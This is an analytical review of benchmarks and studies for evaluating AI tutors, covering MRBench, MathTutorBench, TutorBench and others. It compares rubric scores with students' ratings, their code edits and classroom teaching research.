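|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | Has the tutor recognised a mistake? | Yes | To some extent | Yes |
| Mistake location | Does the reply point to where it is? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revealing of the answer | Does the reply give the final answer? | No | No | Yes, correctly |
| Providing guidance | Is there a correct and relevant hint, explanation or example? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
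| Actionability | Is it clear what the student should do next? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coherence | Does the reply fit what the student said? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tutor tone | Is it encouraging, neutral or offensive? | Encouraging | Neutral | Encouraging |
| Human-likeness | Does it sound natural? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hint misses on mistake identification because "look again" suggests an error without quite saying so. MRBench gives no partial credit, so "to some extent" counts the same as "no". For each dimension, the desired annotation match rate is the percentage of a tutor's replies that received the desired label:

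$$\text{match rate} = 100 \times \frac{\text{replies with the desired label}}{\text{all replies by that tutor}}$$

Both replies get six desired labels out of eight, although they represent opposite choices in the assistance dilemma. Maurya and colleagues keep the eight rates separate and leave the relative importance of the dimensions to future work. That is reasonable, but it means a developer whose tutor improves on actionability and gets worse on guidance can't tell from MRBench whether the change was good.

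The table gives the match rates for the human tutors and two of the seven models. It omits tone because the paper reports conflicting figures for the experts' tone.

| Dimension | Novice tutors | Expert tutors | GPT-4 | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | 43.3% | 76.0% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Mistake location | 16.7% | 63.0% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Answer not revealed | 80.0% | 90.6% | 53.1% | 80.7% |
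| Providing guidance | 11.7% | 67.2% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| Actionability | 1.7% | 76.0% | 46.4% | 74.5% |
| Coherence | 50.0% | 79.2% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Human-likeness | 35.0% | 87.5% | 89.6% | 90.6% |

GPT-4 revealed the answer in about 47% of its replies, and Maurya and colleagues concluded that it was a good question-answering system but a relatively poor tutor. That conclusion depends on their decision that a reply should never reveal the answer. They chose this rule because most of the conversations were short and the mistakes came early, but they didn't test whether students learned less from replies that gave the answer. Withholding the answer is also not enough to make a good tutor. Novice tutors withheld it in 80% of their replies, but a typical reply was "this is a good try", and only one reply in 60 made the next step clear.

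Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, outscored the human experts on five of these seven dimensions, including human-likeness. It may have scored higher because it was the better tutor, or because its replies were longer. They averaged 229 characters, compared with 85 for the experts' replies, which left more room to name a mistake, locate it and explain it. The match rates don't measure which reply a ten-year-old would prefer or learn more from.

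The four annotators all had postgraduate degrees in computer science, but they were not expert raters in the sense used for Google's panels. The team did not require teaching experience because they thought a potential user of the tutor could judge the replies well enough. The labels are reasonably reliable. On 40 conversations that two people labelled independently, the average kappa was 0.71 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement). Maurya and colleagues did not compare the labels with any learning outcome. They list this as a limitation, because labels on single messages can't capture learning gains, which researchers usually observe after a conversation has ended. A Berkeley course has since applied the same dimensions to its own AI tutor.

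### Can a program assign the labels?

People have to label every new model's replies for MRBench, which removes much of the advantage of a benchmark. Maurya and colleagues tried two language models as judges, and most of the correlations with the human labels were negative. They suspect that the models had too little knowledge of teaching. The prompt may also have been at fault, because it used 1 for "yes" and 3 for "no", which made the lowest number the best score on most dimensions. A judge that treated higher numbers as better would produce negative correlations.

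In 2025, a workshop called Building Educational Applications (BEA) turned the problem into a contest, or "shared task". Entrants received 300 mathematics dialogues with labelled tutor replies and built programs to predict the labels on unseen ones. Four tracks used MRBench dimensions, and a fifth asked which tutor had written the reply. Bhattacharyya, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *LexiLogic at BEA 2025 Shared Task*, report the winning scores alongside their own:

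| Track | Best score (macro F1) |
|---|---|
| Mistake identification | 0.72 |
| Mistake location | 0.60 |
| Providing guidance | 0.58 |
| Actionability | 0.71 |
| Identity of the tutor | 0.95 |

F1 is high when a program finds most of the replies that deserve a label and rarely gives that label to others. "Macro" means that each label counts equally, however rare it is. This matters because some labels are much more common than others. In the LexiLogic team's training data, 78% of replies were labeled "yes" for mistake identification. A program that always answered "yes" would be right 78% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.29.

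The programs did reasonably well at recognising whether a reply acknowledged a mistake or made the next step clear. They were weakest at judging the quality of the guidance, which is probably closest to what a developer wants to know. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that judging guidance is inherently harder because it requires an understanding of teaching strategy.

The 0.95 for identifying the tutor is a reason to treat the other scores with caution. Models have recognisable styles, and some are much better than others, so a program can predict the labels partly by recognising the author. In the same training data, 176 of the 250 replies from Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, had a "no" for mistake identification, while every other language model got mostly "yes". A rule that answered "no" for Phi-3 and "yes" for everyone else would reach a macro F1 of about 0.51 without assessing the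 teaching. That rule would be useless for scoring new models, which is why people want an automatic scorer. The contest measured only how well programs reproduced human labels, so its results don't show whether the labels predict learning.

### MathTutorBench and its reward model

In MathTutorBench, Macina and colleagues replaced the separate labels with a single number. The benchmark has seven tasks, each with 327 to 2,004 items. Five test whether a model can solve problems, break them into guiding questions, and check for, locate and correct a student's errors. In the other two, the model writes the tutor's next message, once with a plain instruction to act as an experienced and caring teacher and once with a detailed list of desired teaching behaviours.

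To score these messages, the team trained a reward model, a small language model that reads a conversation and a reply and returns a number for the quality of the teaching. It learned from pairs of replies. For replies from MRBench, the team counted how many desired labels each one had and preferred the one with more. The pencil hint and the pencil explanation, with six each, would not have made a pair. For other data, they preferred guiding questions and moves that probe the student's understanding to replies that contained part of the solution. Leaving out an optional margin, training reduces this quantity for each pair:

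$$L = -\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\right)$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score for a reply, and σ is a function that turns any difference between scores into a value between 0 and 1. The loss *L* is large when the rejected reply scores higher and shrinks as the preferred reply's score rises relative to the rejected reply's.

The team then tested the reward model on 482 unseen examples from Bridge. It scored the expert's rewrite above the novice's original 84% of the time. Large general-purpose models given the same teaching criteria did so less than 70% of the time, and reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary chat preferences did only slightly better than chance. This is good evidence that people choosing between chatbot answers look for something different from what expert teachers try to write. But the experts had rewritten the replies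 according to much the same theory of teaching that the team used to build its training pairs, so the test shows that the reward model recognises that style of teaching without measuring how well the style works.

A model's score is its win rate, the share of its messages that the reward model places above the human teacher's message. These are some of the 2025 results, for models that newer ones have since replaced:

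| Model | Solves the problem | Reaches the right answer after a student's mistake | Win rate, plain instruction | Win rate, teaching instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 94% | 74% | 64% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 84% | 50% | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% | 13% | 64% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 88% | 49% | 6% | 7% |

Macina and colleagues read their results as a trade-off between knowing mathematics and teaching it, and the Qwen model, built for mathematical reasoning, fits that description. The Llama result is more worrying, because this very small model reached the right answer in only 13% of the conversations where a student had gone wrong, yet tied with Google's specialised tutor on the plain win rate. A tutor that cannot follow the problem can evidently still ask the kind of question that the reward model scores highly. MathTutorBench does at least report the other tasks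 next to the win rate, so a careful reader would notice the mismatch.

GPT-4o's win rate rose from 50% to 82% when its instructions listed behaviours such as nudging the student and asking guiding questions, an edit a developer can make in a minute. The edit certainly made its replies more like those the reward model was trained to prefer, and it may have made them that much better for learners. Macina and colleagues warn that models could optimise for the score in ways that lead to worse tutoring. They did not test the score against learning outcomes, and they present the benchmark as a way to choose which models are worth studying with real students. It is useful for that purpose only if the models it screens out teach less than the ones it keeps.

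### TutorBench and its 15,220 criteria

Scale AI's *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) has 1,490 items in six high-school science, mathematics and computing subjects. Subject experts wrote a separate checklist for each item, with between 3 and 39 criteria per checklist and 15,220 in total. More than half the items, 828, include an image, such as a photograph of a student's handwritten work. Depending on the item, the model has to answer a student's follow-up question about an explanation, assess a finished solution, or give a hint to a student who is stuck partway.

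An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. Critical criteria have a weight of 5 and the rest a weight of 1. Some describe serious faults and have a weight of −5. The score for an item is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of the weights of all criteria the reply meets}}{\text{sum of the positive weights}}$$

The pencil problem can illustrate TutorBench's scoring, though the benchmark's own items are harder. If the student asks for a hint, an expert might write five criteria: the reply points to the first step (+5), gives a hint she can act on (+5), is encouraging (+1), credits her for taking away 10 (+1), and reveals the final answer (−5). The hint meets the first two and scores 10/12, or 83%. The explanation meets the first, third and fourth but also reveals the answer, so it scores 2/12, or 17%.

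If the student had asked for an explanation, the expert might want the reply to explain why three boxes means multiplying (+5), give the correct total (+5), be encouraging (+1) and credit the correct step (+1). The explanation would then score 100% and the hint 0. TutorBench's main advantage over a general rule against revealing answers is that an expert looks at the particular student and decides what she needs. But each score is only as accurate as that expert's guess about what an invented student needs.

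Srinivasa and colleagues checked the AI judge on 250 items that three experts had also graded. The experts agreed with one another at an average of 0.75, and the judge agreed with them at 0.78, so it applies the checklist about as well as another expert. If these figures are simple proportions, the experts disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether a reply met even a narrow criterion, while two people tossing coins would disagree half the time. Srinivasa and colleagues report no comparison between TutorBench scores and learning outcomes.

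When the benchmark came out in October 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 55.65% and GPT-5 had 55.33%. The team deliberately selected hard items, testing each candidate on five leading models and keeping it only if at least three scored below 50%. The results therefore don't show that the best AI tutors do barely half of what a good tutor should.

Scale Labs' *TutorBench* leaderboard has 27 entries, none dated after March 2026. Meta's Muse Spark leads with 68.55%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 56.62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro is still third, above the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro (52.99%), GPT-5.2 (53.49%) and the best Claude Opus 4.6 entry (53.68%). This is surprising because Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the five models used to select the difficult items, which should have put it at a disadvantage against its successors. Either most companies' models improved greatly at other things but not at tutoring, or the checklists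 measure something that newer models do less, such as covering every point at length. Muse Spark's 12-point lead is also hard to interpret, since it could reflect better teaching or training on similar checklists.

People outside research have started to use these scores as evidence of progress. The newsletter Edtech Insiders quotes Jennifer Carolan of the investment firm Reach Capital, who was impressed that a team in her Stanford class got onto the TutorBench leaderboard within a few weeks. The newsletter also notes that most education companies don't test their products on any published benchmark.

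### A closing question scores well on one benchmark and badly on the other

MathTutorBench and TutorBench can score the same behaviour differently. MathTutorBench's reward model gives higher scores to replies that ask the student a guiding question. TutorBench grades one final message against a full checklist, so a tutor that stops to ask a question loses points for the items it would have covered later.

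Srinivasa and colleagues tested ChatGPT's study mode on TutorBench, where it scored 46.94%, against 55.33% for GPT-5 without study mode. Many study mode replies covered part of the problem and then asked whether the student wanted to continue. Later messages might have covered the missing points if the student had answered, but TutorBench has no later messages. The team acknowledges that the benchmark is unsuitable for such replies and left study mode off the main leaderboard. The format doesn't explain the whole gap, however. Study mode's complete replies also met fewer criteria because they were shorter, and in one example it called a student's solution solid when the solution contained an error.

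*Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) draws a common set of criteria from MathDial, MathTutorBench, Google's LearnLM work and the EduBench benchmark. Most of these criteria concern whether the chatbot responds to the student's particular state and asks guiding questions. An AI judge scores each exchange on them and, separately, on "student uptake", or what the student does with the help.

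TutorMoments, a benchmark from the Seattle research institute Ai2, tests how models handle the assistance dilemma. It uses key moments from tutoring transcripts, half of which call for support and half for pushing the student harder. A model gets credit only for doing what suits the moment, so one that always helps, or always asks another question, will fail about half of them. Someone still has to decide which response each moment calls for.

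### Longer horizons

A good tutor remembers what a student struggled with last week and returns to it before she forgets it, which single-message benchmarks can't measure. *LongTutor* (Li, Zhang and colleagues) presents a benchmark built from real, expert-annotated learning logs. The model has to find the relevant evidence in a student's history, diagnose what she knows and choose what to teach next. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly tests a whole teaching workflow, from diagnosis to adapting support over time.

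EduClaw-Bench goes furthest in this direction. It runs AI agents as tutors for 30 days with simulated learners, whose behaviour comes from real knowledge-tracing data. These data are records of students' right and wrong answers, which researchers use to estimate what each student knows at any point. The benchmark tested combinations of agent software and models, including GPT-5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen models. According to Edtech Insiders, almost none of the combinations tutored well throughout. They had trouble remembering learners' progress, spacing out practice and sticking to a strategy.

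These are plausible weaknesses, and a benchmark that scores a single message would miss all of them. But the learning in EduClaw-Bench is simulated. If the simulated learners forget a little too slowly, or benefit a little too much from hints, the error affects all 30 days. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of the field, warns that such small biases can compound over many interactions and substantially distort the ranking of tutoring strategies. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues observe that researchers have done surprisingly little to measure how good simulated students are. The benchmark's results are therefore predictions about learning, and checking them would require a month-long study with real students.

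### Wider criteria

Other benchmarks from 2026 cover more of a tutor's job. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) uses case studies from special education and educational psychology to build 923 dialogues with students with challenging behaviour. The best of 11 models met a given criterion only 55.8% of the time when it had to write its own reply. Models were better at picking a suitable strategy from a list than at carrying one out.

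*ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on general ability, safety, basic teaching and "high-level cultivation", meaning judgements about students' broader development, such as how to help a struggling student manage her emotions. The average of the four scores is little help in choosing among the top six models, which all fall between 83.1 and 83.7. They differ much more on the separate parts. Gemini 3.5 Flash leads on basic teaching with 94.6 but has the lowest safety score, 70.2. Two models trained specifically for education did not lead on either basic teaching or high-level cultivation.

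Across the nine models, safety and basic teaching scores had a correlation of −0.83. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training a model to refuse requests makes it less open, and so a worse teacher. I am cautious about this explanation because the correlation may partly reflect differences between Chinese and American models. The safety tests include content that is sensitive specifically in Chinese schools, on which Chinese models refuse far more often, and the three American models have the top three teaching scores. Among the six Chinese models alone, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.57, which could easily be chance with so few models. The basic teaching part also has only 45 items, so each is worth more than two points, and Gemini's 0.2-point lead over GPT-5.4 is not meaningful.

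Jiang and colleagues did not test ELBench scores against learning outcomes either. They acknowledge that scoring a finished transcript can show what kind of teaching move the tutor made, but not whether the move helped anyone learn. They expect future benchmarks to pair fixed items like theirs with a part that involves learners.

In July 2026, Arizona State University and the EDSAFE AI Alliance, a US coalition concerned with AI in schools, proposed a non-commercial benchmark based on the science of learning. The university's announcement, *Future-Proofing Human Flourishing* (2026), describes 15 domains grouped under cognitive foundations, pedagogical design and measurement accountability. More than 100 education developers, learning scientists and civil rights advocates contributed, according to *ASU, National Coalition Unveil Framework for Classroom AI*. The proposal partly addresses the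 complaint that technology companies define good teaching for themselves. It is still a working document, and its sponsors are asking for views on what the benchmark should evaluate, so there are no scores yet to compare with what students learn.

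## How rubric scores compare with student ratings and student behaviour

Most benchmarks don't include a real student's reply to the tutor. When a university gives an AI tutor to a whole class, researchers can see what each student did after reading the tutor's message and, if she rated it, whether she found it helpful. They can then check whether rubrics are worth their cost. If rubric scores only repeat the students' ratings, a developer may as well use the ratings, which are almost free. If the two disagree, the rubric may be measuring something students miss, or it may be measuring nothing, since random scores would disagree with the ratings too.

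### Two tutors in a Berkeley programming course

*The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares rubric scores with student ratings and behaviour, using 10,235 code submissions from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. About 1,000 students take the course each semester. An automatic grader tests each submission, and an AI tutor comments on any that fail a test. Students can resubmit as often as they like without penalty, so the logs contain their code from before and after each comment.

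The course used one tutor in autumn 2024 and another in autumn 2025, both built on GPT-4. The baseline tutor received the problem, the student's code, the grader's output and the student's earlier submissions, with instructions to guide the student's next steps. The misconception tutor had an extra step, in which it picked likely misunderstandings from a list written by the instructors before writing a comment that addressed them. The researchers sampled ten problems that appeared in both semesters, which gave 3,188 submissions from 681 students for the baseline tutor and 7,047 from 958 students for the misconception tutor.

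An AI judge, GPT-4.1, labelled the comments on MRBench's eight dimensions. The figures are the percentage of comments that received the desired label. For tone, the Berkeley team accepted neutral comments as well as encouraging ones, whereas MRBench accepts only encouraging ones.

| Dimension | Baseline tutor | Misconception tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | 94.20% | 98.20% |
| Mistake location | 89.96% | 95.81% |
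| Answer not revealed | 93.95% | 99.65% |
| Providing guidance | 88.96% | 89.85% |
| Actionability | 89.15% | 87.99% |
| Coherence | 95.61% | 98.69% |
| Tutor tone | 100% | 100% |
| Human-likeness | 99.56% | 99.94% |

Both tutors scored close to the maximum. The misconception tutor was clearly better on five dimensions, but by less than six points on each, and the small differences in guidance and actionability could be due to chance. A developer with only this table would conclude that the 2025 tutor was a little better, partly because it almost never gave the answer away.

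### Whether students used the comments

The same AI judge then compared the student's code before and after the edit. For each sentence in the comment, it decided whether the sentence had influenced the edit and, if so, whether the student had applied it correctly. If a student acts on three of a comment's four sentences, two of them correctly, the comment's use score is 75% and its success score is 67%.

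| Assignment | Use, baseline | Use, misconception | Success, baseline | Success, misconception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3% | 82.5% | 26.3% | 56.0% |
| 2 | 71.7% | 80.9% | 32.6% | 51.6% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 82.4% | 49.0% | 51.7% |
| 4 | 73.8% | 86.3% | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| 5 | 64.0% | 84.9% | 47.7% | 52.7% |

Students used a larger share of the misconception tutor's comments than of the baseline tutor's on every assignment, by 9 to 21 percentage points. They also applied the misconception tutor's comments correctly far more often on the first two assignments. The differences in correct use on assignments 3 and 5 could be due to chance, and the baseline tutor did better on assignment 4.

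The misconception tutor also scored higher on the rubric, so Niousha and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that behaviour reveals differences that rubric scores don't capture. The scores didn't show the size of the difference in use or indicate that the tutor's advantage in correct edits would fade. On the later, harder assignments, its lead in identifying mistakes, locating them and withholding answers grew.

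Some of the difference in use may come from writing style. Praise can't lead to a code edit, so a tutor that writes fewer sentences of praise gets a higher use score without helping students more.

The researchers also compared comments from the same tutor. Comments with the desired rubric label had higher average use scores on every dimension they could test, meaning students were more likely to act on them. Success scores were much the same with or without that label on most dimensions, so students were hardly more likely to get the edit right.

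### When the tutor gave the answer away

The exception was comments that revealed the answer, which broke the rubric's rule but led to more correct code. For the baseline tutor, the average success score was 67.8% when the comment revealed the answer and 50.9% when it didn't. For the misconception tutor, the averages were 79.4% and 53.0%.

Niousha and colleagues suspect that students copied, though their data can't confirm it. If a comment contains the corrected line, a student can paste it in, pass the test and get a perfect success score without understanding the line. Alternatively, the tutors may have revealed answers mostly when the remaining error was tiny, such as a `<` that should have been `<=`. Almost any useful hint gives away the answer to an error like that, and most students would have fixed the code anyway. Copying still seems the more likely explanation for most of the difference,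 because revealing the answer was the only rubric violation associated with higher success, and a finished line of code is the only kind of help a student can apply correctly without thinking.

The misconception tutor's 79.4% also comes from very few comments, because it revealed the answer in only about 25 of 7,047 comments (0.35%). The baseline tutor's figure is more reliable because it comes from up to about 190 comments.

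A developer who measured only successful edits would therefore reward a tutor for handing out answers. Using the rubric guards against this, but its scores can't show whether the students who copied answers learned less.

### What the students' ratings tracked

After a failed submission, students could rate the tutor's comment on a five-point scale. The top two points were "helpful, all fixed" and "helpful, not all fixed", and the other three were for comments that were unhelpful, confusing or wrong. In total, 913 students gave 3,869 ratings, covering about 38% of the sampled submissions.

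The researchers then fitted three logistic regressions to predict whether a rating would be "helpful", meaning in the top two points. These models estimate how each factor changes the odds of a helpful rating when the others stay the same. One included the rubric labels, another the use and success scores, and the third included both. All three adjusted for which tutor wrote the comment. None included the tone dimension, because every comment had an acceptable tone.

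None of the models predicted the ratings well. Pseudo R² measures how much better a model predicts ratings than one that gives every comment the same chance of being rated "helpful", and 0 means no improvement. It was 0.0048 for the rubric model, 0.0047 for the behaviour model and 0.0064 for the combined model.

Among the rubric labels, only guidance had a clear link to helpfulness in both models that included it. Its coefficient in the combined model was 0.349, so comments with good guidance had about 1.42 times the odds (e^0.349) of a "helpful" rating. Comments that identified the mistake had lower odds, and Niousha and colleagues suggest that students dislike being told only what is wrong. I would not make much of this, because the effect was not significant in the rubric-only model and nearly every comment identified the mistake. Students rated comments that withheld the answer slightly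 lower, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The behaviour model predicted students' helpfulness ratings no better overall than the rubric model did. This is surprising, because the rating scale included whether the student had fixed her code. Niousha and colleagues describe behaviour as more strongly associated with perceived helpfulness than the rubric is, and the use and success scores do have clear, positive coefficients. The odds of a "helpful" rating were about 54% higher when a student used every sentence of a comment than when she used none.

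The weak link between rubric scores and student ratings doesn't show that the rubric measures something valuable that students overlook, because a label shared by 98% of comments can't explain much of the variation in ratings. The labels were also noisy. Two people checked 20 interactions and agreed well with each other (kappa = 0.76), but GPT-4.1 agreed less well with them (0.65 with one and 0.44 with the other). The statistical models also didn't account for differences between individual students, some of whom rate everything generously while others rarely do.

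The comparison between the tutors has a larger weakness, because the researchers didn't randomly assign students to them. The 2025 class may have had more programming experience or more practice with chatbots. The judge may also have credited a comment for an edit the student made after reading the grader's output. The study had no learning test, so it can't show which tutor taught more. Niousha and colleagues acknowledge all three problems and propose randomised comparisons within a semester, with tests afterwards.

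### What counts as giving the answer away

Researchers say a tutor has leaked the answer when it reveals what the student was supposed to work out. The leakage rate depends on what they count as revealing the answer.

MRBench counts only the final answer as a leak. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), which tests whether tutors treat different groups of students fairly, also counts part of the answer, an equivalent form of it, or a key intermediate result. For example, if the problem is 2 × 12, a tutor that says "20 + 4" has leaked. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains tutors by trial and error, uses a stricter rule to reject conversations. The tutor may not name the key method before the student has tried anything, even inside a question. It may name the method after an attempt, or demonstrate it on a different problem. An AI judge votes three times on each conversation and must quote the offending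 message to reject it.

Suppose a student asks how to start solving x² − 5x = 0. The three definitions would probably treat these invented replies as follows:

| Tutor's reply | MRBench | *EduFair-Bench* | *The Assistance Dilemma* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What have you tried so far?" | No leak | No leak | No leak |
| "What do you get when you factor out x?" | No leak | No leak | Leak |
| "It factors into x(x − 5) = 0." | No leak | Leak | Leak |
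| "x is 0 or 5." | Leak | Leak | Leak |

The question about factoring is harder to judge. Many rubrics reward guiding questions, and this one leaves the student something to do, but by asking it the tutor makes the only difficult decision for her. A tutor who asked only questions like this could have a leakage rate of zero on MRBench while the student did only algebra she already knew. The Berkeley tutors' low leakage rates therefore don't rule out that their comments did much of the students' thinking for them.

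A general helpfulness score hides the choice between guiding a student to the answer and leaving her something to work out. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) has a rubric for written feedback that scores these separately. Feedback that walks the student through the correct answer gets full marks for guidance, because it is very likely to improve her work, but zero for leaving her something to work out. This design is sensible as long as the two scores stay separate. A developer who adds them together, or asks an AI judge for one overall score, can no longer tell whether a tutor earned its points by explaining well or by doing the student's work.

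### From a yes or no to a scale

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, used a five-level scale to measure how much help a chatbot gave in 14,637 replies to 203 students on an introductory AI course at an American university. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o-mini, and its only instruction was to be a helpful assistant.

| Level | What the reply does | Share of replies |
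|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Gives no real help with the task | 2.2% |
| Prompting | Asks the student to think or try | 2.0% |
| Hinting | Points to a concept, function or error | 0.3% |
| Explaining | Explains an approach the student must still apply | 40.3% |
| Solving | Gives a complete solution she can use directly | 55.2% |

More than half of the replies did the task for the student, and the true share is probably higher. When Lee and colleagues labelled 300 replies by hand, they found 57 complete solutions that their automatic classifier had marked as explanations, and only 9 errors in the other direction. In Ai2's *TutorMoments* benchmark, which uses moments picked out by experienced mathematics teachers, models with minimal instructions also often helped too much and rarely pushed students to do more.

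The level of help was related to what students did next. After an explanation, 40.5% of their next messages were questions about concepts, compared with 26.0% after a complete solution. They asked the chatbot to write something else more often after a solution than after an explanation. The association was weak overall, but it held among students who had made the same broad type of request.

Lee and colleagues also checked the scale against students' scores on three exams taken without the chatbot. They first predicted each score from the student's earlier results and the kinds of messages she had sent, then added the average level of help she had received. Adding the level of help explained only another 1 to 2 percentage points of the variation in scores, an increase that could be due to chance. More help was associated with slightly higher scores on the first two exams and slightly lower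 scores on the third.

This is weak evidence that the level of help doesn't matter. Nearly all the replies were at two neighbouring levels, which the classifier often confused, so the students' averages can't have differed much. The prediction also accounted for what students asked for, which partly determines how much help they get. And since the students never used a tutor that withheld help, the study can't show how they would have done with one. It does show that a measure can be related to a student's next message and still hardly help predict her exam score.

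### The same instructions, a different experience

A tutor can follow the rule about withholding answers and still be difficult to work with. Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan at the University of Cambridge ran an experiment with 149 students aged 16 to 18 at an English sixth-form college. They randomly assigned each student a human tutor, an AI tutor called Khanmigo Lite, or web search with its AI features switched off. Both tutors were supposed to guide students towards the answer without giving it. The task had eight mathematics questions in two sections, all above the level students would normally reach at school, and students could choose how many to attempt (Ennion, 2025, *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors*).

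Students worked for two rounds of 20 minutes, rating their effort and the difficulty after each. The results, from News Anyway, favour the human tutor on most measures:

| Measure | Human tutor | Khanmigo Lite | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in perceived difficulty between rounds (five-point scale) | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Felt stressed afterwards | 5.8% | 19.2% | 32% |

Students with the human tutor attempted the most questions overall, though attempts in the AI group rose slightly more between rounds, by 0.4 on average. By the end, the AI group reported working significantly harder than the human-tutored group. The type of support did not affect whether students chose easy or difficult follow-up problems.

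The stress figures involve few students. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *研究：AI辅导解数学难题与减压 效果不及真人教师*, the analysis included 154 valid questionnaires. The percentages fit 3 stressed students out of 52 with the human tutor, 10 out of 52 with the AI and 16 out of 50 with web search, and these group sizes add up to 154. If those counts are right, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference between the human and the AI, so chance could plausibly explain it. The evidence for a difference between the human tutor and web search is much stronger.

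Ennion thinks a chatbot is worse than a teacher at noticing when a student is confused, frustrated or losing interest. This may be why the AI kept students working without making the problems feel much easier. A rubric that scores only the text of the tutor's messages could easily miss this weakness, because a tutor that hasn't noticed a student is about to give up can ask the same question as one that has.

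The stress and effort ratings are not a measure of learning, however. In the Harvard physics classes, students felt they had learned less from the lessons that taught them more. The AI group's extra effort could have been useful practice, or just the work of getting usable answers from a chatbot. A later test without help could distinguish the two, but the reported results don't include one. The study was also a single session at one college, and the researchers caution against applying its results to every chatbot or teacher.

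### What a rubric adds to a satisfaction score

A rubric most clearly adds a record of who did the work. A Berkeley student who pasted in the tutor's line and one who found the bug herself could both have working code and both click "helpful", but a label for revealed answers can distinguish them. The label is therefore useful as a warning, particularly for a developer training a tutor to raise ratings or successful edits. The evidence for the other criteria is weaker. When comments met those criteria, students used them more often, but correct use was hardly more common.

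Neither measure covers the students who don't ask for help. Chalkbeat's *AI can help students learn new material, but many aren't using it* reports that in a trial of Khanmigo in Tennessee middle schools, students used the tutor on only about a third of the days they spent on Khan Academy. Many who did write to it went off topic or tried to get it to give them the answer. An expert rater might give the tutor high marks for refusing, even if the student learned nothing from the exchange.

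Ratings and rubrics also cover only the current problem. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* audits published studies and finds that researchers often evaluate a tutor's teaching but much less often measure what people learn from it. There is especially little evidence on whether students can use what they learned on new problems or still remember it later.

The Berkeley logs could help a little here without new data collection, because they include each student's first submission on a problem, made before the tutor has commented. Researchers could check whether students who had been given an answer did worse on their first try at the next problem that needed the same idea. Because this is homework, students could still have had help from friends or other chatbots, and those who got answers may have been weaker to begin with.

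## Observation studies: teaching rubrics and pupils' progress in classrooms and human tutoring

Schools have scored far more teachers on rubrics than anyone has scored AI tutors, and they have yearly test results for those teachers' pupils. A classroom study can include more than a thousand teachers, so it can show much more reliably than a comparison of a dozen AI tutors whether students learn more from higher scorers.

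Two American projects supply most of the evidence. The Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, funded by the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, filmed volunteer teachers of mathematics and English in six school districts. The project's *Gathering Feedback for Teaching* (2012) covers 7,491 videos of 1,333 teachers, scored by about 900 raters. The National Center for Teacher Effectiveness (NCTE) studied roughly 350 fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics teachers in four districts over three years.

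### How observers score a lesson

Both projects used the Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS), which suits any subject, and Mathematical Quality of Instruction (MQI), which is specific to mathematics. A CLASS observer watches 15 minutes of a lesson and scores about a dozen aspects from 1 to 7, such as how the teacher handles misbehaviour and whether class discussion builds towards understanding. An MQI observer scores segments of seven and a half minutes on a three-point scale. One MQI item is the remediation of student errors. If a pupil adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5, a teacher who finds out why the pupil added the denominators should score higher on this item than one who just repeats the correct procedure.

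Observers have to prove they can use the rubric. MET raters trained for 17 to 25 hours, then scored videos that experts had already scored. To pass on CLASS, raters needed at least 70% of their scores to be within one point of the experts'. The average pass rate across the rubrics was 77%. Raters who passed took a shorter test at the start of every shift, and the roughly 10% who failed it could not score that day. The MRBench annotators, by comparison, needed no teaching experience.

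### How researchers estimate value-added

A value-added score is an estimate of how much a teacher's pupils gained beyond what their earlier results predicted. A statistical model predicts each pupil's end-of-year test score from the pupil's earlier scores and background and from the earlier scores of classmates. The teacher's value-added score is then

$$\text{value-added} = \text{pupils' average actual score} - \text{pupils' average predicted score}$$

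If the model predicts an average of 60 for a class and the pupils average 63, the teacher's value-added is 3 points.

A cooperative class could raise both the teacher's observation score and the pupils' test results, which would make the rubric look more predictive than it is. MET therefore compared a teacher's observation scores from one class with the same teacher's value-added score from a different class.

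Value-added can still mislead if some teachers regularly get pupils who were going to improve anyway. Guarino and Stacy (2012), in *Review of Gathering Feedback for Teaching*, warned that this could bias MET's method, because schools had not assigned pupils to teachers at random. In MET's next study, *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?*, Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues (2013) addressed much of this concern by randomly assigning more than 1,100 teachers to classes. They had first predicted each teacher's effectiveness from a mix of earlier test gains, observation scores and pupil surveys. According to a summary by the research centre J-PAL, a one-unit difference in predicted effectiveness corresponded to a 0.96-unit difference in achievement on state tests, where a perfect prediction would give 1. On more demanding tests, the figure was 0.66. These results support the mix as a whole, but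 don't show how well the rubric would have predicted achievement alone.

### What the scores say about two teachers

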